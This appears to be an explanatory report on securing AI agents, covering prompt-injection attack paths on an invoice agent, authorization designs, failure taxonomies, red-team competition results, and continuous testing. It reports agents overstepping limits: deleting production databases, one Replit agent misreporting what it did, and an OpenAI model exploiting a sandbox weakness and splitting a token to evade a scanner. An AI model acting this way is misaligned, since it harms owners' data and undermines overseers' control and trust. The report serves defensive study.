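Tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. A system that can both read sensitive data and send messages can disclose that data, and one with a command line and unrestricted network access can bypass the controls on every other tool. OpenAI therefore recommends testing tools in combination as well as individually.

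A gateway controls only the tools that send their calls through it, and many harnesses come with their own command line, file access or web access, which may bypass it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests putting the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. A separate credential broker can hold the keys, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway has no access to them.

Finally, people without access to a system can get an agent to use its access for them. This is the confused-deputy problem, which David C warned about and Norman Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A stranger who emails the accounts mailbox can't query the firm's supplier records, but may persuade the invoice agent to do so. Mellafe Zuvic argues that an agent becomes a confused deputy when the software around it checks only that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form. The untrusted model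 then supplies both the action and the only evidence that someone authorised it.

OpenAI offers three terms for assessing the result. An agent's *reachable surface* is all the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. For the invoice agent, that includes every email address in the world. An agent's *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the controls in place. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else makes an independent decision.

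### From a stranger's email to a leak

An attack on the invoice agent might go like this:

1. A stranger sends the accounts mailbox a message that looks like a query about an unpaid invoice. Hidden text tells the agent to include the bank details of all the firm's suppliers in its reply.
2. The agent reads the message during its normal work.
3. It queries the supplier records with its own valid credential.
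4. It sends the reply.

Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it out. A single tool can supply all three. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store code, that could read private code, read public issues written by anyone, and publish proposed changes.

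The third part is harder to remove than it sounds. Willison points out that an agent can leak data through any web request, such as loading an image, or by giving the user a link to click. The firm would therefore have to check more than the mail tool, since even the payment reference could carry a few characters of stolen data with each transfer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes, such as payments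 and deletions, that can cause harm even if no data leaks.

The firm can cut the path in three places. It could let the agent read mail only from known suppliers, but this would stop it from handling new suppliers, and an attacker might break into a known supplier's mailbox. It could hide bank details from the agent, which needs only the order number and amount to check an invoice. Or it could limit outgoing mail to colleagues and the addresses in the supplier records, and hold everything else for a clerk. The firm should both hide the bank details and limit the recipients, since neither would interfere much with checking invoices.

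The list of permitted recipients must be stored where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise the stranger could email the agent instructions to add a new supplier to the list and then write to that supplier. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) makes the same point about approvals, which an attacker can forge if the text of an email can mark a recipient as confirmed.

The Rule of Two is a useful check, but its properties are matters of degree. Meta counts an email agent as lacking the third property if it can send mail only to trusted recipients or only after human approval, but that agent still sends mail, and somebody has to decide which recipients to trust. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

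### The worst loss

The firm can calculate the most money the agent could lose. Suppose an attacker gains complete control of its payments, and the firm takes two hours to notice. With a limit of £500 per payment and 40 payments an hour, the loss could reach

£500 × 40 × 2 = £40,000.

A daily cap of £2,000 would reduce this to £2,000. The model isn't an input to the calculation, so the result stays the same if the firm switches to one that is far more capable or far easier to fool.

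The cap also makes the loss depend much less on how quickly anyone notices the attack. If an attack went unnoticed from six on Friday evening until six on Monday morning, the hourly limit would allow a loss of £1.2 million. The daily cap would allow £8,000, because the attack spans four calendar days. The cap resets at midnight, so an attack that straddles it could take £4,000 in two hours, unless the firm applies the cap to any 24-hour period.

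The payment system has to enforce the cap itself, because the model could ignore a limit written in the agent's instructions. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The cap must also cover all of the agent's sessions together, or an attacker could multiply the loss by starting several.

This kind of calculation does not work for data. One email can contain every supplier's bank details, so a limit of one email an hour would barely slow a theft. To protect confidential information, the firm has to limit what the agent can read and where it can send that information.

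### Why permission to use a tool isn't enough

Many deployers control access by choosing which tools to show the agent. Mellafe Zuvic calls this *capability gating* and distinguishes it from *per-call authorisation*, which decides whether a call with particular inputs may go ahead. Checking that the inputs are well formed can't replace per-call authorisation, because a thief's account number is as well formed as a supplier's.

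He examined the public code of three agent-building toolkits: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three let developers choose an agent's tools. By default, none of them checked the values in each call against a policy and blocked calls that failed. Developers can add such a check, and he doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. He didn't examine Stripe's remote servers, which may have further controls.

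To demonstrate the problem, he gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal process made the change in a simulated shop. He then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a checkpoint he had written, which blocked it because the attacker's account wasn't on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate blocks any tool that its policy doesn't cover, any restricted input that isn't on an approved list, and any amount outside the permitted range. It also requires a key for certain actions, which helps to stop them from running twice, and if it hits an error, it refuses the request.

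Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 ways of getting past ScopeGate, such as invisible characters and misspelt tool names, and none worked. A model acting as an attacker made 29 unauthorised attempts, which also failed, although it adapted to the reason given for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked none of ten legitimate requests, but with so small a sample, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

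One of those tests showed that an earlier version of ScopeGate allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in computing. Checking whether this value exceeds the limit returns false, so the payment went through. A deterministic control can give the same wrong answer every time, so the controls need testing too.

Even a check on every value may miss the purpose of an action. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary permission systems can enforce a rule but can't determine what authority a particular request justifies.

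### Enforcing permissions for each task

Several recent designs try to derive an agent's permissions from the user's request and then enforce them with ordinary software.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans the work. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, that model plans from the user's request, while a second model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails and other untrusted content. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies rules to these labels.

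In the invoice example, a hidden instruction could make the second model return the wrong account number, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. The false number would still carry a label showing that it came from an email. If the firm requires payment account numbers to come from the supplier records, the interpreter blocks the payment. A sandbox can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

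*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rules that cover the name of each tool and its inputs. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. An SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions about the rules, checks whether each proposal would widen or narrow the agent's permissions. Narrower rules take effect automatically, but wider ones need approval. If one of the recent messages told the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent could not do so without approval for a new rule.

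Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel and office work with malicious instructions planted in the data. It reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The agent remained about as useful as before on both. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo widened the agent's permissions, so a person would have had few changes to approve.

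These results are weaker evidence for deterministic control than they look. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every request for wider permissions. This switched off the solver's main safeguard, so much of the protection must have come from a language model writing sensible rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's results may cause Progent's update process to loosen its rules. Requiring approval is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the person approving reads the request.

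*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong input. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, and an attacker's message supplies a different account. A list of permitted tools would let the payment through. ToolFence turns the user's request into a permission for one $100 payment to the intended recipient, and an ordinary program checks each tool call against it. If a legitimate task needs something the original permissions left out, a separate language model decides whether to add it.

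### What tight limits cost

A tightly restricted agent may not be much use. For example, an invoice agent that can't read mail from strangers can't process a new supplier's first invoice. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that narrower access may make agents less usable. One open research problem it lists is *adaptive least privilege*, which means granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them afterwards. It considers the problem open partly because much of an agent's value lies in recurring tasks. OpenAI also warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards tools their company doesn't govern.

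Li and colleagues measured this drawback for several defences using the same model, Qwen3-max. The defences included PromptArmor, which removes suspicious content before the agent reads it, and Tool Filter, which has a model choose the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed on AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo | Long-horizon attacks that succeed |
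|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| PromptArmor | 0.8% | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| Tool Filter | 1.5% | 48.3% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 29.4% |

The objection is right about some designs. Tool Filter reduced the agent's task completion rate by 18 percentage points and CaMeL reduced it by 23.2, while ToolFence reduced it by only two. CaMeL also took almost 13 times as long as the undefended agent, compared with 1.63 times for ToolFence. These results suggest that precise limits can interfere less with legitimate work than crude ones. Removing a tool prevents its legitimate uses as well as its harmful ones, while fixing the recipient of a payment only prevents payments to other people.

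PromptArmor did nearly as well as ToolFence on AgentDojo but much worse on *long-horizon attacks*, which spread their instructions over many records. This supports the view that deployers should not rely on filtering alone.

Li and colleagues designed one of the systems they compared, so their ranking needs independent confirmation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL more favourably, reporting that it stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while keeping comparable task performance. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program in advance.

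Li and colleagues also tested which limits matter by removing parts of ToolFence one at a time and running it on Agent Security Bench with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the input checks raised the rate of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%, and the agent completed hardly any more tasks. Removing the ability to add permissions during a task barely changed security, but it cut task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent managed with no defence. A deployer who wants a useful agent therefore needs strict input checks and a quick way to approve a missing permission.

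*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a small loss of usefulness, at most three percentage points across eight benchmarks. Its system checks each call just before it runs, because an earlier review of the tool may not be enough. The paper describes two email tools with identical code. One tool's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who checked only the code would approve both. However, the tested version can restore calls that one of its checks has blocked, so the results don't show how much usefulness the stricter version, which has a mathematical guarantee, would lose.

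The firm can calculate how much work the invoice agent's daily cap leaves for its clerks. With a limit of £2,000, the agent can make only four payments of £500 before a clerk has to take over. If the firm pays £10,000 in small invoices each day, clerks will handle at least £8,000 of that. The firm can raise the cap, and the inventory shows what it would risk by doing so. Weighing the clerks' work against that risk seems a better way to decide than relying on a general impression that the model is trustworthy.

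Some harm is still possible under any of these limits. Progent and ScopeGate don't control what an agent writes to its user, so the invoice agent could still report that a false invoice is genuine, and a clerk might pay it. ToolFence failed in one case where the user's own request named the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the payment matched the request.

The long-horizon attacks are the most troubling, since more than a quarter of them succeeded even against ToolFence. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model then allows it. A deployer is unlikely to find such a route by reading an inventory, because each step may look legitimate on its own.

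## The case for testing the assembled system for its failures

Those who would put most of the effort into testing argue that many failures appear only when a particular model is combined with particular tools, data, memory and people. To find these failures, they say, somebody has to run the whole system and watch what it does.

PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and the backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* gives the sequence, based on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credentials problem. It tried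 to fix the problem itself, using a token that was intended for a limited function but in practice gave broad rights over the firm's infrastructure at Railway, its cloud provider. One call deleted a storage volume, with no confirmation step. The backups were on the same volume, and the newest restore point was months old.

This failure required an agent that improvised around an obstacle, a token with wider rights than its purpose suggested, a deletion that needed no confirmation, and backups stored beside the data they were meant to protect. A coding benchmark might well have rewarded the improvising. An access list giving the token's purpose would have looked harmless. A list of its actual rights would have looked worse, but still wouldn't have shown that a login problem in staging could lead the agent to use the token. A test in a full copy of the setup, with a broken credential planted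 in it, might have shown this, provided the copy included the token.

### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team makes the clearest case for this kind of testing. In April 2025 it published the first version of a taxonomy of failures for testers to look for. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team started with failures it had found in the company's own agents, had other groups at Microsoft vet the list, and refined it through interviews with outside practitioners.

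The taxonomy sorts failures in two ways. The first separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society, as when an agent gives some users worse service without being told to. The second separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, such as failures in the messages agents send each other, from existing ones, such as bias or invented facts, which matter more once a system can act on them.

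Version 2 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking and bases the second on twelve months of tests against deployed agents. Version 2 adds seven categories, which the table explains in plain words, with a made-up case for the agent that handles a firm's invoices.

| Added category | What goes wrong | A case for the invoice agent |
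|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Someone tampers with an outside component, such as a plugin or a prompt template, and its wording changes what the agent does | A new template for reading invoices tells the agent to skip the order check |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the job quietly replace the agent's final aim | The agent sets out to clear a supplier's "overdue" balance instead of checking it |
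| Inter-agent trust escalation | One agent claims an identity or rights it doesn't have, and another acts on the claim | A compromised mail agent tells the payment agent that it speaks for the finance director |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that works by looking at a screen follows instructions in an image or in text that people can't see | A scanned invoice carries a line too small for a clerk to notice |
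| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | An early email presents a false account number as the usual one |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the standard connections between models and tools | The description of a currency tool changes how the agent uses the payment tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or its rules for seeking approval | The agent tells a stranger that payments of £500 or less need no approval |

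The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

The last category is mostly the mildest in a chatbot, but in an agent it shows an attacker how the system is set up. Microsoft's testers report that many of their most damaging attacks depended on details the system had disclosed, often because they simply asked. Prompt injection through outside content was their most reliable way in. They often combined it with *memory poisoning*, in which the injected text gets the agent to save an instruction that it follows in later sessions without another injection. The failure they exploited most consistently was in human approval, because people gave it too readily or the agent could be led to bypass it.

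The team concludes that tests of the model alone won't reveal session contamination or false claims between agents, since these develop over several steps and components. That seems right, but the team's published summary gives frequencies only in phrases such as "very high", without counts of systems or attempts. A deployer can use the findings to decide what to test, but not to estimate how likely each failure is.

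### OWASP's list

The best-known alternative comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced ten categories in December 2025. Five closely match Microsoft's: goal hijacking, supply chain flaws, memory and context poisoning, insecure messages between agents, and exploitation of the trust people place in an agent's explanations. Three more are tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution. The last two are cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated systems, and "rogue agents", which conceal things or act on their own account. Unlike OWASP's list, Microsoft's additions give visual attacks and disclosure their own headings.

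Some of the same people worked on both lists, so the overlap isn't independent confirmation. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that its red team helped shape the OWASP list, and two leaders of that team sat on OWASP's review board. A deployer could sensibly start from either list and add the items that appear only in the other.

A category can also point to the wrong remedy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the "Replit meltdown" as their example of a rogue agent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of the company SaaStr during a code freeze, after the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. It then misreported what it had done. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident and traced the deletion to a database that the agent's development work shared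 with the live site. A team that filed the incident under rogue agents might look for a better-behaved model, when the first step should be to separate the development database from the live one.

### From an agent's actions to its risks

A general list still has to be matched to a particular system. Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework does this by starting from what the agent can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines a "capability" as an action the system can carry out by itself with its tools, such as running code or making payments. It uses actions rather than tools as the unit of analysis because several search tools may allow the same action and one connector may allow many.

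The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer lists the agent's capabilities, its components (model, tools, instructions and memory) and its design, which covers how agents are linked, who has access and what gets logged.
2. For each item, the developer considers three kinds of failure. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction. A central register holds the resulting risks, each with the harm it could cause.
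3. The team scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those below the organisation's thresholds.
4. The register links each remaining risk to controls. The team adopts them and then judges whether the risk left over is acceptable.

In one worked example, an agent that searches the web and writes research reports has 38 applicable risks. Scoring reduces them to ten, which call for 17 controls. An agent that builds and deploys simple apps has 48 applicable risks, and 25 remain after scoring, partly because the imagined company sets a lower threshold.

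The scoring step can go wrong without anyone noticing. In their app builder example, Khoo and colleagues rate the accidental deletion of a database at three out of five for impact because the app will only ever run in staging. The PocketOS agent was also working in staging. They kept the risk because their threshold was three. A company with a threshold of four would have dropped it, relying on an untested separation between environments.

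Documenting a control doesn't show that it works. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the company's hosted version of the register, contains 46 risks and 108 controls but doesn't yet link any of them to a test, so the deployer has to do that.

### The test plan

The three kinds of failure in the Singapore framework are a convenient way to generate tests. Applied to the invoice agent's power to pay suppliers, they might produce these entries, with invented results:

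| Field | The agent performs badly | An outsider manipulates it | A tool malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Pays the wrong invoices | Pays an account named in a hostile email | Pays one invoice twice |
| Tools | Mail search, payment drafting | Mail search, payment drafting | Payment drafting |
| Trigger | A clerk asks it to pay "Friday's invoices", meaning those due on Friday, not those that arrived then | An email presents a new account number as the supplier's | The payment system accepts a draft, then times out before confirming it |
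| Effect | Some suppliers get their money early and others late | A thief gets up to £2,000 a day | The firm has to ask for its money back |
| Detection | Compare payment dates with due dates | Compare payees with the supplier records | Search for repeated invoice numbers |
| Existing safeguard | None | The payment system accepts only accounts in the supplier records | The daily cap, which limits the loss but doesn't prevent the error |
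| Test | 50 runs, five wordings | 300 runs, 60 different emails | 100 runs with time-outs |
| Result | Wrong invoices in 6 runs | No payments, 9 blocked attempts | Double payment in 4 runs |

Each result also needs a date and the versions of the model, harness and tools, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies. The second column shows why attempts are worth recording as well as harm. The safeguard worked in all 300 runs, but the model tried to pay the thief in nine of them. The firm now knows that if somebody relaxed the rule about accounts, it would be relying on a model that sometimes tries to make such payments.

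The tester should read the result from the payment system and the outbox, not from the agent's summary. Wang and colleagues have ordinary code inspect the final state of the environment because the Replit agent's account of its actions was wrong. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) adds that, before the run starts, testers must set up logging on every channel the agent could misuse, because they can't count actions that weren't logged.

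Repeating the run with only the suspected cause removed can show whether that cause matters. If the agent also pays the wrong invoices when the clerk's request is clear, the wording isn't the problem, so a rule about wording won't fix it.

### Failures without an attacker

Most of the publicly recorded harm from AI agents seems to have involved no attacker, though attackers are what security teams are used to looking for. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of incidents involving agents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent carried out its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard.

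The team then turned reports into experiments. For each report, AI agents wrote an offline copy of the situation and a matched control that lacked only the cause given in the report. In the Replit case, the agent's task is to fix a bug in a demonstration app. In one version, the app's tests share the production database and wipe it when run, while in the control they use a temporary database. Current models destroyed the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

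The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. Agents using five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. All five models caused more harm in replications without an attacker than in replications of prompt injection.

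These rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because every replication recreates a situation in which an agent has already failed. The figure of 62 out of 72 may also exaggerate the share of accidents, since a quiet theft may be less likely to reach the press than a wiped database. Still, the matched controls make the replications much better evidence about causes than a collection of news stories. The team had to correct 76 of the 253 records against better sources, and found two that the sources contradicted. One of the two blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

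Some of these accidents begin with a misread or incomplete instruction. *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. It can then complete the task and still do damage by taking a step that served the goal but that the user never authorised. To deal with vague instructions, the Singapore register recommends stating the agent's role and what lies outside it, defining what counts as success, and telling the agent what to do when a request is ambiguous. In the test plan above, the agent would be told to ask the clerk which Friday invoices they want.

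Other accidents come from acting too early or doing too much. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks such as deleting a file that a project no longer needs. Some agents removed the wrong file without checking which other files depended on it. In file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. In tasks that involved running software, up to 53% of runs altered the working environment, for example by installing components. These figures are for the worst agents tested, and typical rates are lower. The agents often appeared to have finished the job, so a test that checked only the end product would have passed them.

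#### Poor recovery from errors

Tools often fail, and a useful agent then looks for another way to finish the task, even one that may skip a safety step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. When the scanner is unavailable, the agent uploads the report unscanned. The user gets what they asked for and has no reason to complain.

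Ma and colleagues ran seven models through 12 tasks that each included a protective step, such as making a backup before editing a file or checking access before querying a database. When the team made the protective tool fail, agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 when it made tools fail at random. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task.

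More surprisingly, the agents also acted without the required protection in about a third of the runs in which nothing broke, so much of the problem did not come from how they recovered from failures. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs, but because it never dropped a protection after a failure, a tester who looked only at how agents responded to failures would have given it a perfect score.

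Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better. DeepSeek Flash, one of the two newer models, kept the protection in all 36 runs with a targeted fault. In a second experiment, the other newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and in 20 of 36 when the tool could fail three times. Telling the agents about the problem didn't reliably help. In 68 runs, they continued with an unprotected action after a trustworthy check had reported that the protection was missing.

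Enforcing the rule outside the model did help. The team counted 97 losses of protection without this enforcement and none in 576 scheduled runs with it, but blocking the action left many tasks unfinished. With faults present, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks when the system just blocked it, and 21 of 33 when the system also told it how to satisfy the rule. The invoice agent would need similar help after a time-out, such as a way to look up whether the first payment went through.

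### What attack tests have found

The early tests of prompt injection now matter more for their design than for their success rates. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 study by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), of an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark whose four simulated settings include office work, travel and banking, and fixed several bugs in it. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Working with the UK's AI Security Institute, the team then used one set of office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team hadn't used to develop them.

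The model has long been superseded, but the gap is still instructive because both figures describe the same agent on the same benchmark. If published attacks rarely succeed, that may show only that the developer has seen them too. To learn how well a system resists a determined attacker, a deployer has to have someone attack that system.

Public competitions test assembled AI systems for failures on a large scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan AI, a security company, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as healthcare and finance. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Instructions hidden in content that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. The higher rate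 for hidden instructions is worrying for agents with tools, because even a deployer who restricts who can use the agent often can't control who writes the content it reads.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per forbidden behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models broke their rules on nearly all of them. Every attack had already succeeded at least once, so these results apply to an attacker with a collection of proven attacks rather than to an average one. The study also found little connection between a model's robustness and its size or general ability. For example, attack success rates differed substantially between o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar ability.

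Results from 2026 are better but not reassuring. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a later contest with 13 models, more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. The two contests used different scenarios, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A deployer who is short of time could therefore start with attacks that have beaten a strong model.

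As with reliability scores, an average can hide the cases that matter. Across five of the attack tasks in the January 2025 study, the average success rate was 57%. These tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, which was among the attacks that often succeeded. A firm should therefore set a limit for each kind of harm.

### The effect of repetition

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, matters for prompt injection too. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 5% chance per attempt becomes

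1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

over 25 attempts. At the rates from the 2026 contest, 25 attempts would succeed at least once about 12% of the time against the most robust model and 89% of the time against the least robust.

The January 2025 study shows how far real attacks depart from this formula. The researchers tried each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25. If the attempts had been independent, practically every attack would have succeeded by the 25th try, but in a fifth of cases every attempt failed. The likely explanation is that some attacks nearly always work while others hardly ever do, a pattern METR also found in ordinary tasks.

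That is limited reassurance for the defender, because a real attacker wouldn't send the same message 25 times. After a few failures they would change the wording, as the red team did when it went from 11% to 81%. Testers should therefore vary the attacks as well as repeat them, and treat the independence formula as a reasonable warning, though it predicts poorly.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much testing a strong claim needs. To keep the chance of a break-in over 25 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt has to be about 0.2% or lower. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 1,460 varied attacks with no successes. For an irreversible action, removing the permission or limiting the damage is usually easier than establishing by testing that the model almost never misuses the permission.

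### Running the tests on every change

A red team's report describes the system as it was on the day of the test. A new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can bring back a failure the team had fixed. Software engineers handle this problem with *continuous integration*, in which tests run automatically on each proposed change and a failed test can block the change.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* presents RAMPART, a free tool that applies the same practice to agents. An engineer writes each scenario as an ordinary software test, which operates the agent through connecting code and checks which tools the agent called and what changed. For the invoice agent, one test might put a hostile email in a dummy mailbox, ask the agent to process the morning's email, and fail if the agent sends a message to any address not in the supplier records. When the firm gives the agent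 another tool, the engineer can submit a test for it at the same time. New weaknesses that the red team finds and failures in use also become tests.

RAMPART can also run a test repeatedly and require a minimum share of safe runs. Microsoft gives 80% as an example. That threshold may be acceptable for formatting a summary, but not for making a payment. If attempts are independent, an agent that resists an attack 80% of the time would fail at least once in 25 attempts more than 99% of the time. Short tests are as unreliable for measuring safety as they are for measuring ability. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would meet the 80% threshold about 38% of the time in a test of ten runs, but less than 2% of the time in a test of 100.

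The extra runs needn't be expensive. Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning their whole set of replications at between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. The tests can also lead to simple fixes. The team tried adding a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the production database. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. Developers can write such a warning only after someone has found the hazard.

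An automated suite still has two weaknesses. First, it mostly catches failures that someone has already seen, and the rise from 11% to 81% in the January 2025 study shows that it may offer little protection against an attacker with new ideas, so fresh red teaming has to continue alongside it. Second, RAMPART's most developed tests concern prompt injection, while most of the recorded harm involved no attacker. A deployer who used only those tests would have to write others for cases such as an ambiguous request or a payment that timed out.

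Another objection is that testing the assembled system comes late, because the system has to be built first. Microsoft largely accepts this. It says the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always go back to a design decision that nobody questioned early enough, such as giving the agent a particular tool, and that the system is largely built by the time a red team finds the problem. The second tool in the release, Clarity, is meant to help by questioning a team about its plans before anyone writes code. It also has several AI reviewers look for ways the design could fail, and flags the analysis for review when the plans change. If the firm had asked at that stage what happens when a payment times out, it could have prevented the double payments in the test plan by giving every payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject repeats.

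## The case for widening access in stages under human supervision

Some of an agent's limits will appear only in use, because real work involves conditions that nobody thought to include in the test environment. Advocates of staged access therefore treat early use as part of the testing. They start the agent on low-risk tasks whose effects are easy to undo, watch what it does, and give it more access as evidence accumulates. If it does something nobody predicted, they find out before it has enough access to do much harm.

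### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. During that use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught.

In one incident, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its result on GitHub.

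In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and had its program rejoin them when it ran. Its stated purpose was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions, because a series can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

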